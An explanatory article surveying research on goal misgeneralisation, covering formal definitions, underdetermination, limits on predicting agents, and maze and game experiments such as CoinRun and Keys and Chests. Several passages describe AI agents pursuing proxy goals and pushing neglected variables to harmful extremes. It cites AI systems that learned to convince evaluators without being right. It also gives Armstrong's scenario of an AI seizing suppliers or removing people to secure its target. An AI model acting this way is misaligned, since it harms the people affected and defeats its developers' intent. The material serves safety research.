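# Goal misgeneralisation when learned concepts meet new features of the environment

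## What goal misgeneralisation is, and four ways an environment can be new

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system still acts competently under conditions that training never covered, but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training.

Suppose a company trains a system to tell happy people from sad ones, using a large set of correctly labelled photographs, none of which shows a robot. By the end of training, the system makes no mistakes on them. Some years later, robots with moulded smiles are common, and the system rates every one of them as a happy person. This may be harmless as long as the ratings are only recorded. But if another machine acts on the ratings, and scores better the more happy people the system counts, it can improve its score by ordering robots. On every training photograph, the rule "a smiling face is a happy person"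 gave the same answer as the rule the company intended, so the perfect score was no evidence of which rule the system had learned.

People had this worry before the term existed. Bill Hibbard once proposed machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and would then take what they had learned as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the essay *Magical Categories* that such a machine would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiling faces. Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a similar example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He said that if an AI is rewarded for videos of happy people, a universe full of such videos fits the reward best. But he thinks a system with a good model of the world should not find it very hard to consider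 the hypothesis that the videos show actual humans who are sometimes happy. He calls this a strong belief and adds that he has not proven it.

### The terms

A *feature* is a property of a situation that can take different values, such as colour, shape or height. A *concept* is a rule, explicit or learned, that sorts situations into those that fall under a category and those that do not. It can be hard to say what counts as a single feature. Armstrong's example is a picture of one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each stroke of each digit would also distinguish the zeros from the ones quite well, so the picture holds hundreds of usable features. Which of them are worth separating depends on which ones later stop varying together.

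Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which developers score what an agent does with a *reward function* and adjust the agent to raise the score. The agent learns a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. A *utility function* also assigns numbers to outcomes. The term can mean the objective that developers train on, as in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), where a weather-reporting system gets 1 for a correct answer about a measurement and 0 for anything else. It can also mean whatever the finished agent actually pursues, and goal misgeneralisation is a gap between that and the training objective.

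A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those that come later. In the weather example, temperatures in training might average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, and the system might later receive reports from a hotter country, where the average is 20°C and the standard deviation 4°C. A *proxy* is a feature or goal that correlates with the intended one in training but may stop doing so later. Smiling, for example, is a proxy for happiness. An *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and states an agent uses to model the world. The ontology of a simple chess program contains pieces and squares, but no players or table.

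### Competent, and aimed at the wrong thing

The term "goal misgeneralisation" dates from 2022. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. An earlier version used the term "objective robustness failure"; Langosco, Koch and colleagues took the new term from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which extends the idea to any learning system.

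Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained on a reward function R, the intended objective. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if, after the environment changes in some respect, it earns little reward because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward function R′. They call R′ the behavioural objective.

The word "appearing" needs a precise definition, since with enough ingenuity one can read a goal into almost any behaviour. Their formal definition therefore compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. The first is that the trajectory came from an agent pursuing some reward function R. Averaging over the candidate reward functions, each weighted by a prior η(R), gives the trajectory's probability under this explanation, p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η(R). The second is that it came from a "device", a policy that optimises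 nothing, and a similar average over devices gives p_dev(τ). A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The same method gives a probability for each candidate reward function R′, so an observer can compare how well different goals fit the behaviour.

They also name two necessary conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and a proxy must track the intended objective during training but diverge from it afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so they do not determine whether a given agent will learn the proxy.

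Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without reward functions. They call a model capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with a different goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require the model to have desires or an internal representation of a goal. It is stricter than Langosco and colleagues' definition in one respect, because it excludes systems that could not have pursued the intended goal in the new setting.

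An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows the difference between a misdirected agent and an incompetent one. Their agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for an incorrect one. In training, an expert partner visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead swapped the expert for a partner that always takes a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and followed it, collecting one penalty after another, even though it could observe its own past rewards. A stuck or random agent would usually have scored 0 or 1, and the capable one did much worse. The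 main reason for treating this failure separately is that an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach states that a broken agent would never reach by chance.

Competence here includes adjusting to change. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every distribution shift. Their weather reporter faces such a shift when the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" every day. A robustly capable reporter whose reward depends on the actual weather would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements or from the usual wind. No real system fully meets this standard, so researchers have to examine each case to see what went wrong.

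A low score alone doesn't show whether a policy is pursuing the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also reports how well each policy did on game levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for the same behaviour, and how well it achieved the proxy on levels where the two conflict. The proxy was never used in training. One of the games, in which keys open chests and only the chests matter, has no clean proxy score, so its measure is the number of keys the agent carries. The conflicting levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

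The other related failure is goal misspecification, where the reward is wrong from the start because the goal that a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, lists it with goal misgeneralisation among the ways a model can come to have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. In one experiment that the report cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws an incorrect general lesson from its training data. The report's example is a game-playing agent that ignored a coin once researchers had moved it from its usual place.

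The smiling robots could result from either misspecification or misgeneralisation. If the company's labellers wrote "happy" under every smile, they trained the system on the wrong thing, and it learned what they taught. It is misgeneralisation only if the labels recorded actual happiness, perhaps established by interviews, and the smiles in the photographs happened to match. Both kinds of training can produce identical systems, but better labels on the same photographs would fix only the misspecified one.

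Researchers have largely kept the 2022 definition. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it and examines the wider question of whether someone who knows how an agent's training went can predict its behaviour in new environments. The experiments cover more than 100 training pipelines, with over 250 new environments for each.

### Four kinds of novelty

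"Distribution shift" covers situations that differ greatly in what the agent could have learned beforehand, and so in what its developers could have done about the shift.

In a *broken correlation*, features that always occurred together in training now occur separately. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may learn only to tell white from green, and a picture of a fox on snow then breaks the correlation between animal and background. Franklin and colleagues hold that nearly all human concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of correlated features, which leaves many correlations that could break. The classifier had access to both features, and both varied in training, but the data did not determine which one the label depended on. A few pictures of foxes on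 snow would have done so. Armstrong's toy version of the happy-person classifier has the same structure. Each smiling face in its training images carries the word "happy" and each unsmiling one the word "sad", so the system can learn to read either the faces or the words.

A *background feature* is one that had the same value throughout training. Suppose every vehicle in the training pictures is white, including the vans and bicycles, and the system then meets a red car. The system can detect colour, but because colour never varied, the data give no evidence about whether it matters. "White thing with four wheels and a low roof" fits the pictures exactly as well as the same description without "white". Almost anyone would still call a repainted car a car, which is Armstrong's standard case of an easy extension. The smiling robot also differs from the training examples in a background feature,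 since every face in the photographs was human, but in that case the feature turned out to be essential. The two training sets don't show which constant features people would ignore and which they would insist on. Developers can vary a background feature once they have thought of it, but any set of photographs has a great many features that stay constant.

With a *new dimension*, the agent begins to represent a feature it did not represent before. A householder might judge kitchen air safe if there is no smoke or smell. Then a new detector shows carbon monoxide, which has no smell. The air passes both old tests but could still kill someone. Before the detector, the householder could not have stated the better rule or learned it from examples, because they had no way to describe the air that included carbon monoxide. The researcher Kaj Sotala argued more generally in 2015 that if an agent's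 concepts had N dimensions and now have N+1, something may meet every old criterion and still differ from what people would prefer if they knew about dimension N+1.

The stricter definition of goal misgeneralisation is hard to apply to this kind of novelty. An agent with no access to the missing feature, and no quick way to acquire it, may be incapable of the intended goal, in which case Shah and colleagues class its failure as one of capability. If the agent comes to represent the feature but still follows the old rule, the failure can be one of goals.

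*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) proposes a way for a robot to determine whether a feature it needs is missing from its representation or is present but fails to carry over to new surroundings. A missing feature has to be learned, whereas one that fails to carry over needs more varied training data. A robot that always assumes the feature is missing will keep adding new ones, and each gives it another chance to learn a spurious correlation.

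An *ontology shift* goes further, because the agent replaces the terms it used to describe the world. Before thermometers, "hot" meant what people felt on a summer's day. Physics now defines temperature as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, while neuroscience studies how bodies register heat. Armstrong regards both as direct descendants of the old concept, whereas Newtonian energy and inertial mass each have one fairly clear successor in relativity. An agent that gains a dimension keeps its old features, and its old rule still sorts the old cases, but after an ontology shift the rule may refer to things that the new model does not contain. Even an agent that had learned the original concept perfectly could need to translate it before applying it to anything.

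Armstrong puts all such changes on one continuum, from the repainted car to extreme changes of ontology. He is right that the categories have no sharp borders, since the kind of novelty depends on what the system could already represent. A red car changes a background feature for a system with a colour camera that has only seen white vehicles, but it adds a new dimension for one whose camera was black-and-white until recently. The division is still useful for deciding what to do, because more pictures help with the fox but not with a householder who has no detector.

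With any of these kinds of novelty, the mistake may lie in the human concept rather than in the machine. Franklin and colleagues recount that before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and occurred together with the other features of death. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient out of bed the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. It would be applying the concept exactly as humans had stated it, so humans had to revise the concept, and they adopted brain death instead. The wolf classifier is different because people already knew what a wolf was, and a few more labels from them would correct it. More labels could not have corrected the concept of death until doctors and lawmakers had decided what should count as death.

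## Why training data leave a concept's extension open

More pictures would correct only those of the wolf classifier's confusions that its developers have thought of. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things that fall under it. A simple count shows roughly how much of the extension a training set leaves undecided.

### Counting the concepts that fit

Suppose the classifier registers only three features of a picture, each with two values: the animal's shape (wolf or fox), the ground (snow or grass) and the time (day or night). There are then 2³ = 8 kinds of picture. A concept gives each kind the label "wolf" or "fox", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Suppose also that every training picture shows either a wolf on snow by day or a fox on grass by day. The training data fix the labels of those two kinds, but each of the other six could have either label, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts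 fit the training set perfectly. This is called *underdetermination*, which means that several different concepts or goals fit all the training data equally well.

In general, n two-valued features give 2^n kinds of object, and a training set that covers two of those kinds is consistent with 2^(2^n − 2) concepts. For four features that is 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and for five it is more than a billion. More pictures of the same kinds don't reduce this number, so a million photographs of wolves on snow by day rule out exactly as many concepts as one photograph does.

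Most of the 64 concepts are bizarre. One sorts by shape and another by ground, but a third sorts by shape during the day and calls everything a fox at night. A person would never consider that one, but it makes no mistakes in training.

Each newly labelled kind of picture halves the number of concepts that fit the training data. If the developers add foxes on snow by day, 32 concepts remain, and the one that sorts by ground is ruled out. If they also add wolves on grass by day, 16 remain. Training now covers every kind of daytime picture, so shape and ground are no longer correlated. The last 16 concepts differ only in how they label the four kinds of night picture, so more daytime pictures can't rule any of them out.

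The same reasoning applies to any background feature. If a training set contains no night pictures, a concept that fits it can be changed to give different answers for night pictures only. The two concepts agree on every training picture, so the training labels are equally probable under both. Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses according to how probable each makes the evidence, so training leaves the odds between these two concepts unchanged.

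Many classifiers compute a score instead of comparing whole concepts. The score might be b + w·shape + v·night, where training adjusts the numbers b, w and v to reduce errors. If the programmer codes day as 0 and night as 1, the last term is zero in every daytime training picture. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so v stays where it started. If the programmer codes day as 1 and night as 0, v does change, but b and v affect the score in training only through their sum. A learner that starts both numbers at zero will usually divide that sum equally between them, so half of it will be missing from the score of a night picture. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may therefore disagree about night pictures because of an arbitrary choice about which value to call 0.

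### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) illustrated the problem with emeralds. For some future time t, an object is "grue" if it is observed before t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalisations imply different colours for an emerald first observed after t. "First observed after t" is a background feature here, since it is false of every emerald in the sample.

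Which concept a preference for simplicity favours depends on the terms one starts with. "Grue" seems more complex than "green" because its definition mentions a time. But suppose we define "bleen" as blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker it is the definition of "green" that mentions a time.

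The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which people may extend from observed cases to new ones, from predicates that they may not. Goodman's own criterion was entrenchment, which favours "green" over "grue" because people have used "green" in far more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) finds this solution inadequate. Even if it worked for people, it would be of limited use to a classifier that learns only from labelled photographs, because the photographs contain no record of which predicates people have relied on.

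### From concepts to goals

Friedl and colleagues extend the argument from labels to agents' goals. Let U be the training objective and S the set of distributions that developers can use in training. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and another utility function Ũ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution in S. This ambiguity can be harmless. For example, doubling every reward gives a different utility function but would not change any agent's behaviour. The ambiguity is dangerous when Ũ *substantially diverges* from U, which means that under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U (the paper sets no numerical threshold for "very").

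One example is an agent that learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's labels. If the engineer never makes a mistake on the training code, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies in training. The two goals require different answers when the agent receives code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

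Their definition of goal misgeneralisation combines the two ideas. An agent misgeneralises its goal on a set of new distributions if it is optimal for U under every training distribution, but on the new ones it is optimal for some other Ũ and very suboptimal for U. This is stricter than the two definitions from 2022, which required only competence.

Their Lemma 1 concerns any training strategy that might produce any agent that is optimal for U on S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy might produce an agent that misgeneralises its goal. The proof is short:

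1. Consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution, in training and outside it.
2. On S, the policies that are optimal for Ũ are also optimal for U, because of the ambiguity. The agent is therefore optimal for U throughout training, and the strategy might produce it.
3. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a distribution under which this agent does very badly by U. That distribution must lie outside S, since the agent was optimal for U everywhere inside it.

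The agent in the proof can have a completely accurate model of its environment. So even if Armstrong is right that a good world model makes the intended hypothesis easy to consider, an agent can represent actual happiness accurately and still pursue something else. The lemma gives no reason to expect a better model to correct the goal.

The lemma has a restricted scope. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the environment with the same set of variables. That suits broken correlations and background features. It leaves out new dimensions and ontology shifts. (They also use the lemma to derive a result about whether an AI will report its beliefs honestly.)

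### Possible is not the same as likely

Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. Their example is a strategy that keeps training an agent until it passes some threshold of capability. This strategy is not indifferent between an agent above the threshold and one below it, but it may well be indifferent between two agents that both pass.

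Training methods have an *inductive bias*, meaning that they are more likely to learn some concepts than others that fit the training data equally well. Without this bias, they would hardly work at all. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with seven yes-or-no features, which give 128 possible inputs. Training used 64 of these inputs and testing used the other 64, so 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, rules fitted the training data. A learner that picked one of these rules at random did no better on the test than tossing a coin. A neural network did much better, provided that the correct rule was fairly simple.

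To check that a preference for simplicity was responsible, Mingard and colleagues varied the spread of the network's random initial weights. With a small spread, the probability that a random network computes a particular rule falls by about half for each extra unit of the rule's complexity. The number of available rules doubles with each unit, so the two effects roughly cancel and a random network has a reasonable chance of computing a simple rule. With a large spread, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average rule. This preference was too weak to offset the enormous number of complicated rules, and the network did significantly worse on simple targets.

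Lemma 1 shows that misgeneralisation is possible, but not how often it happens. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what developers know, so the lemma could stop applying if a developer discovered which agents a method favours, even if the method itself didn't change.

A preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended concept. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, the network with the strong preference for simplicity most often learned a rule that was simpler than the correct one. If the intended goal is "happy person" and the proxy is "smiling face", such a preference might well favour the proxy. The experiment used a small network that learned true-or-false rules, so experiments on agents are still needed to establish which goals a large agent will favour.

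### Forecasting an agent from its behaviour

A developer who cannot choose the agent's goal might still hope to predict its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far this is possible. Their main results assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment. The observer does not know the rest of the agent's model of the world. So the uncertainty here is about the agent's model, whereas in Lemma 1 the goal was in doubt even if that model was perfect.

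Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I will relabel A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, two of which have a certain level of blood pressure. In training, A works for two of the five types and B for three, so the AI prefers B. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives them all that level of blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

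The training data don't determine which treatment is better at this blood pressure. Two models match the data exactly, but in one, B would now work for four of the five types and A for only one, while in the other, A would work for four and B for two. Three of the five types never had this blood pressure in training, so there are no observations of how they respond to either treatment at that level. Among the two types that did have it, B works for both and A for one, which gives B a lead of 0.2 across all patients. The other three types make up 0.6 of patients and could all favour A or all favour B, so B's advantage could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

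Bellot and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a general test. Let Y be the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let z be the value that the change imposes. If the agent has no further information about the individual case, an observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

E_d[Y | z] · P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] · P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z).

Here P_d(z) is how often z occurred in training under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility when it did. The left side is the utility of d if all the unobserved cases turn out as badly as possible, and the right side is the utility of d* if they all turn out as well as possible. For the medical AI, B gets 0.4 on the left and A gets 0.8 on the right, so the observer can't rule out A. When the two are swapped, A gets 0.2 on the left and B gets 1 on the right, so the observer can't rule out B either.

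The test also shows why background features are so troublesome for forecasters. The rarer a value was in training, the closer the left side gets to 0 and the right side to 1. If the value never appeared in training, an observer cannot rule anything out.

The second theorem shows that the range of possible behaviour narrows if the agent is also grounded in environments where experimenters have already fixed some of the relevant variables. But according to the third theorem, if the agent learns that the mechanism behind some variable has changed, but not how, an observer can never rule out any decision, no matter what the training data were.

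All this assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider a medical AI that has learned its own notion of health in place of the intended measure. An observer who knows nothing about how the two are related can't infer what the AI will do. Suppose instead that when the intended measure indicates health, the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. Then B's advantage by the AI's own standard is at least −0.64, and A's is at least −0.82, where a lower bound of −1 would give no information. These bounds are informative but very loose, and they don't exclude either treatment.

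The bounds in this last result use only the correlation between the proxy and the intended utility in the original environment. They allow for every way that correlation might break down after the shift, which is part of why they are so loose. Friedl and colleagues therefore seem too harsh when they describe the result as limited to proxies that stay correlated with the intended utility after the shift.

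### Why optimisation makes the gap costly

An agent may have learned to ignore a feature that matters. This would often be tolerable if the agent left the feature alone, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that it often won't. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can affect, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible.

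Suppose a factory produces output x and an amount of smoke s, and people's true utility is x − s². Throughout training, a perfect filter kept s at 0, so the true utility was x and the agent learned to maximise x. Now the agent gets control of the filter and can choose any s from 0 to 10. More smoke allows more output, with x = 10 + 2s.

| Smoke s | Output x | True utility x − s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
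| 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 |
| 10 | 30 | −70 |

The agent chooses s = 10 because that gives the most output, but the resulting true utility is −70. The best choice, s = 1, would have given 11. Controlling the filter loses this agent 80 units of true utility, while a perfectly aligned agent could have gained only 1.

A weaker agent would have done less damage. If it could raise s no higher than 1, it would have made the best choice by accident, and with a limit of 2 it would have gained nothing. With a limit of 100, the true utility would fall to −9,790. Someone watching the agent slowly raise s from 0 would at first see the true utility improve.

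Indifference to s causes damage only when there is a trade-off, in which the agent can get more of what it pursues by giving up something it ignores. If smoke reduced output, the agent would keep s at 0, which is what people want. If smoke had no effect on output, the agent would have no reason to move s in either direction.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, argue that such trade-offs are normal when resources are limited. In their model, people value a set of attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them, and increasing any attribute uses more of a shared budget. They prove in their first theorem that if the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could still reduce a missing attribute and use the freed resources to increase one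 in its objective.

That need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, since the lowest possible value might be acceptable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Roughly, if true utility can't be kept above a given level while some attribute goes to infinity in either direction, the agent will eventually push true utility below any level, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the system optimises, it eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. When it optimises revenue and engagement, people are better off at first, as with the smoke.

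Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered designers who leave something out of the objective. But their proofs depend only on what the agent optimises, so they apply equally to an agent that was given a complete objective but learned an incomplete one.

How bad −70 is depends on what it is compared with. Friedl and colleagues' definition compares an agent with the best possible policy, so "very suboptimal" could describe an agent that helps, but much less than it might have. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose comparing the agent's performance with two values instead. The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and anything below it is harmful. The *orthogonal value* is what they would get if the world followed a very simple course unrelated to their preferences. The closer an outcome is to the orthogonal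 value, the more catastrophic it is.

If the factory would otherwise have carried on with its filter, the baseline value is 10. A crude estimate of the orthogonal value is the average true utility when s is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, which is about −13. The agent's −70 is the lowest value available, so a malicious agent could not have done worse. Marklund and colleagues expect a misaligned agent to do better than a malicious one, and in a world with many variables they are probably right. But the factory has only one free variable, and the agent's goal happens to push that variable towards its worst value.

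*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, disputes Russell's remark. It argues that an optimiser is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. The objection has some merit, because if the factory agent suspected that heavy smoke might ruin the machinery, it might stop well short of 10. But it would be protecting its output, so it would stop wherever the expected output was highest, and there is no reason why that should be anywhere near s = 1.

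Uncertainty can also make an agent more extreme. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Armstrong considers an AI that builds widgets. If it wants as many as possible, taking over the world is an attractive plan. It seems much safer to ask for exactly 15, which it can achieve by running an ordinary factory efficiently. Suppose, then, that its utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected utility is

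−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

The AI can easily bring the second term to zero. But random events will sometimes raise or lower production, so the variance in the first term stays above zero, and the AI can always gain by reducing it further. Even if its target is an ordinary number of widgets, it might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers, or remove people who could interfere, in order to become extremely certain of producing that number.

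## Which feature an agent learns to pursue: experiments in games and mazes

An agent that learns the wrong goal can do a lot of damage, and the theory doesn't predict which wrong goal a given network will learn. Researchers have mostly studied this question by training agents in small games, where they can change one feature of the environment and see where the agent goes.

### Coins, corners and keys

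Langosco and colleagues used games from Procgen, an arcade collection in which a program generates every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. The experimenters then put the coin at random places in new levels. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

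In training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end, and the test separated the two. The result was consistent across ten *random seeds*, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the network's initial weights. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it seems to have hit coins mainly by accident.

A little variety in the coin's position during training changed the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Training had to include enough levels where running to the end would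 sometimes miss the coin, but it did not have to cover the new positions.

An agent can also keep following a proxy despite a good deal of contrary evidence. In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the experimenters. The proxy may have lasted because it still brought the mouse close to the cheese, so a better rule would have helped only a little.

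Evidently, no single number of exceptions is enough in every setting. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language models that learned through reinforcement learning when to use a tool, but relied on superficial cues in the prompt instead of working out whether they needed it. This habit largely disappeared only when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents still learned the proxy even when the levels were varied at random.

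In CoinRun the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly during training, but a game called Keys and Chests shows that a goal can misgeneralise without a perfect match. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test the agent collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

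Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Keys provide more frequent feedback, because an agent that has learned to hunt for keys picks them up more often than it opens chests. "Move right" is an example of a simpler proxy. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, suggests that agents favour this rule because it is so simple in terms of their own actions.

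Some theory now supports the preference for simple rules. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) predict that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward. They observed this in a grid world, where the changes came in sudden steps. If running to the right already earns the full reward in training, the agent has no regret left to reduce, so training does not push it towards a more complex policy.

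A single agent can contain two different proxies. The CoinRun agent has an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. On a set of 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than earlier on, while a visible coin made no significant difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. A developer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

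### Partners, shields and trees

Langosco and colleagues modified their games to produce the failure. The agent that followed a misleading partner from sphere to sphere is better evidence that the failure can arise without such modifications, because Shah and colleagues found it in an existing system that other researchers had built to learn from a partner. The network in that system also had to predict where its partner was, which may well have made it easy to learn a policy based on the partner.

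The partner sometimes disappeared partway through a training episode, so the agent also learned to remember the route. It had much less chance to learn how to respond to repeated penalties, because an agent that follows an expert seldom receives them. That may be why it ignored its penalties when the partner misled it.

Shah and colleagues also built a small grid world with apples, shields and monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

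One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, which were so short that monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They did this less than an agent that always prefers shields would, so their learned goal lay somewhere between the intended goal and that worst case. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

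In the short episodes, the presence of monsters was almost a background feature, and the agents' own actions changed it. An agent also changed its own environment in a world of trees, where it earned a point for each tree it cut down and the trees grew back more slowly when few were left. This agent never stopped learning, so there was no separate test. At first it was too unskilled to cut many trees, and cutting faster was always an improvement. Once skilled, it cleared nearly the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. When the experimenters let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the forest never recovered.

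These experiments give little evidence of how common the failure is, since Shah and colleagues note that they deliberately designed many of their examples to display it. One example that nobody designed for this purpose comes from the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes agents that reached the maximum score by watching the height of the opponent's paddle, which in training was a good predictor of the ball's height. If the opponent starts to move differently, such an agent misses the ball. The cause is the same kind of broken correlation, although the result looks more like a loss of skill than a change of goal.

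### Colour against shape

The CoinRun agent had to choose between an object and a place, but Langosco and colleagues also tested two visual features, colour and shape, against each other. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. In the version by Koch and colleagues, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

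Whether the agent's choice is misgeneralisation depends on whether the designer wanted it to pursue lines or gems, and the rewards in training did not indicate which.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what the agent in the yellow-line experiment could see. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. In a large maze, this reduced the line and the gem to a few pixels each. It erased the line completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. So in many runs the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view.

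They therefore built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible. Training an agent in it took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original finding. But when the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line.

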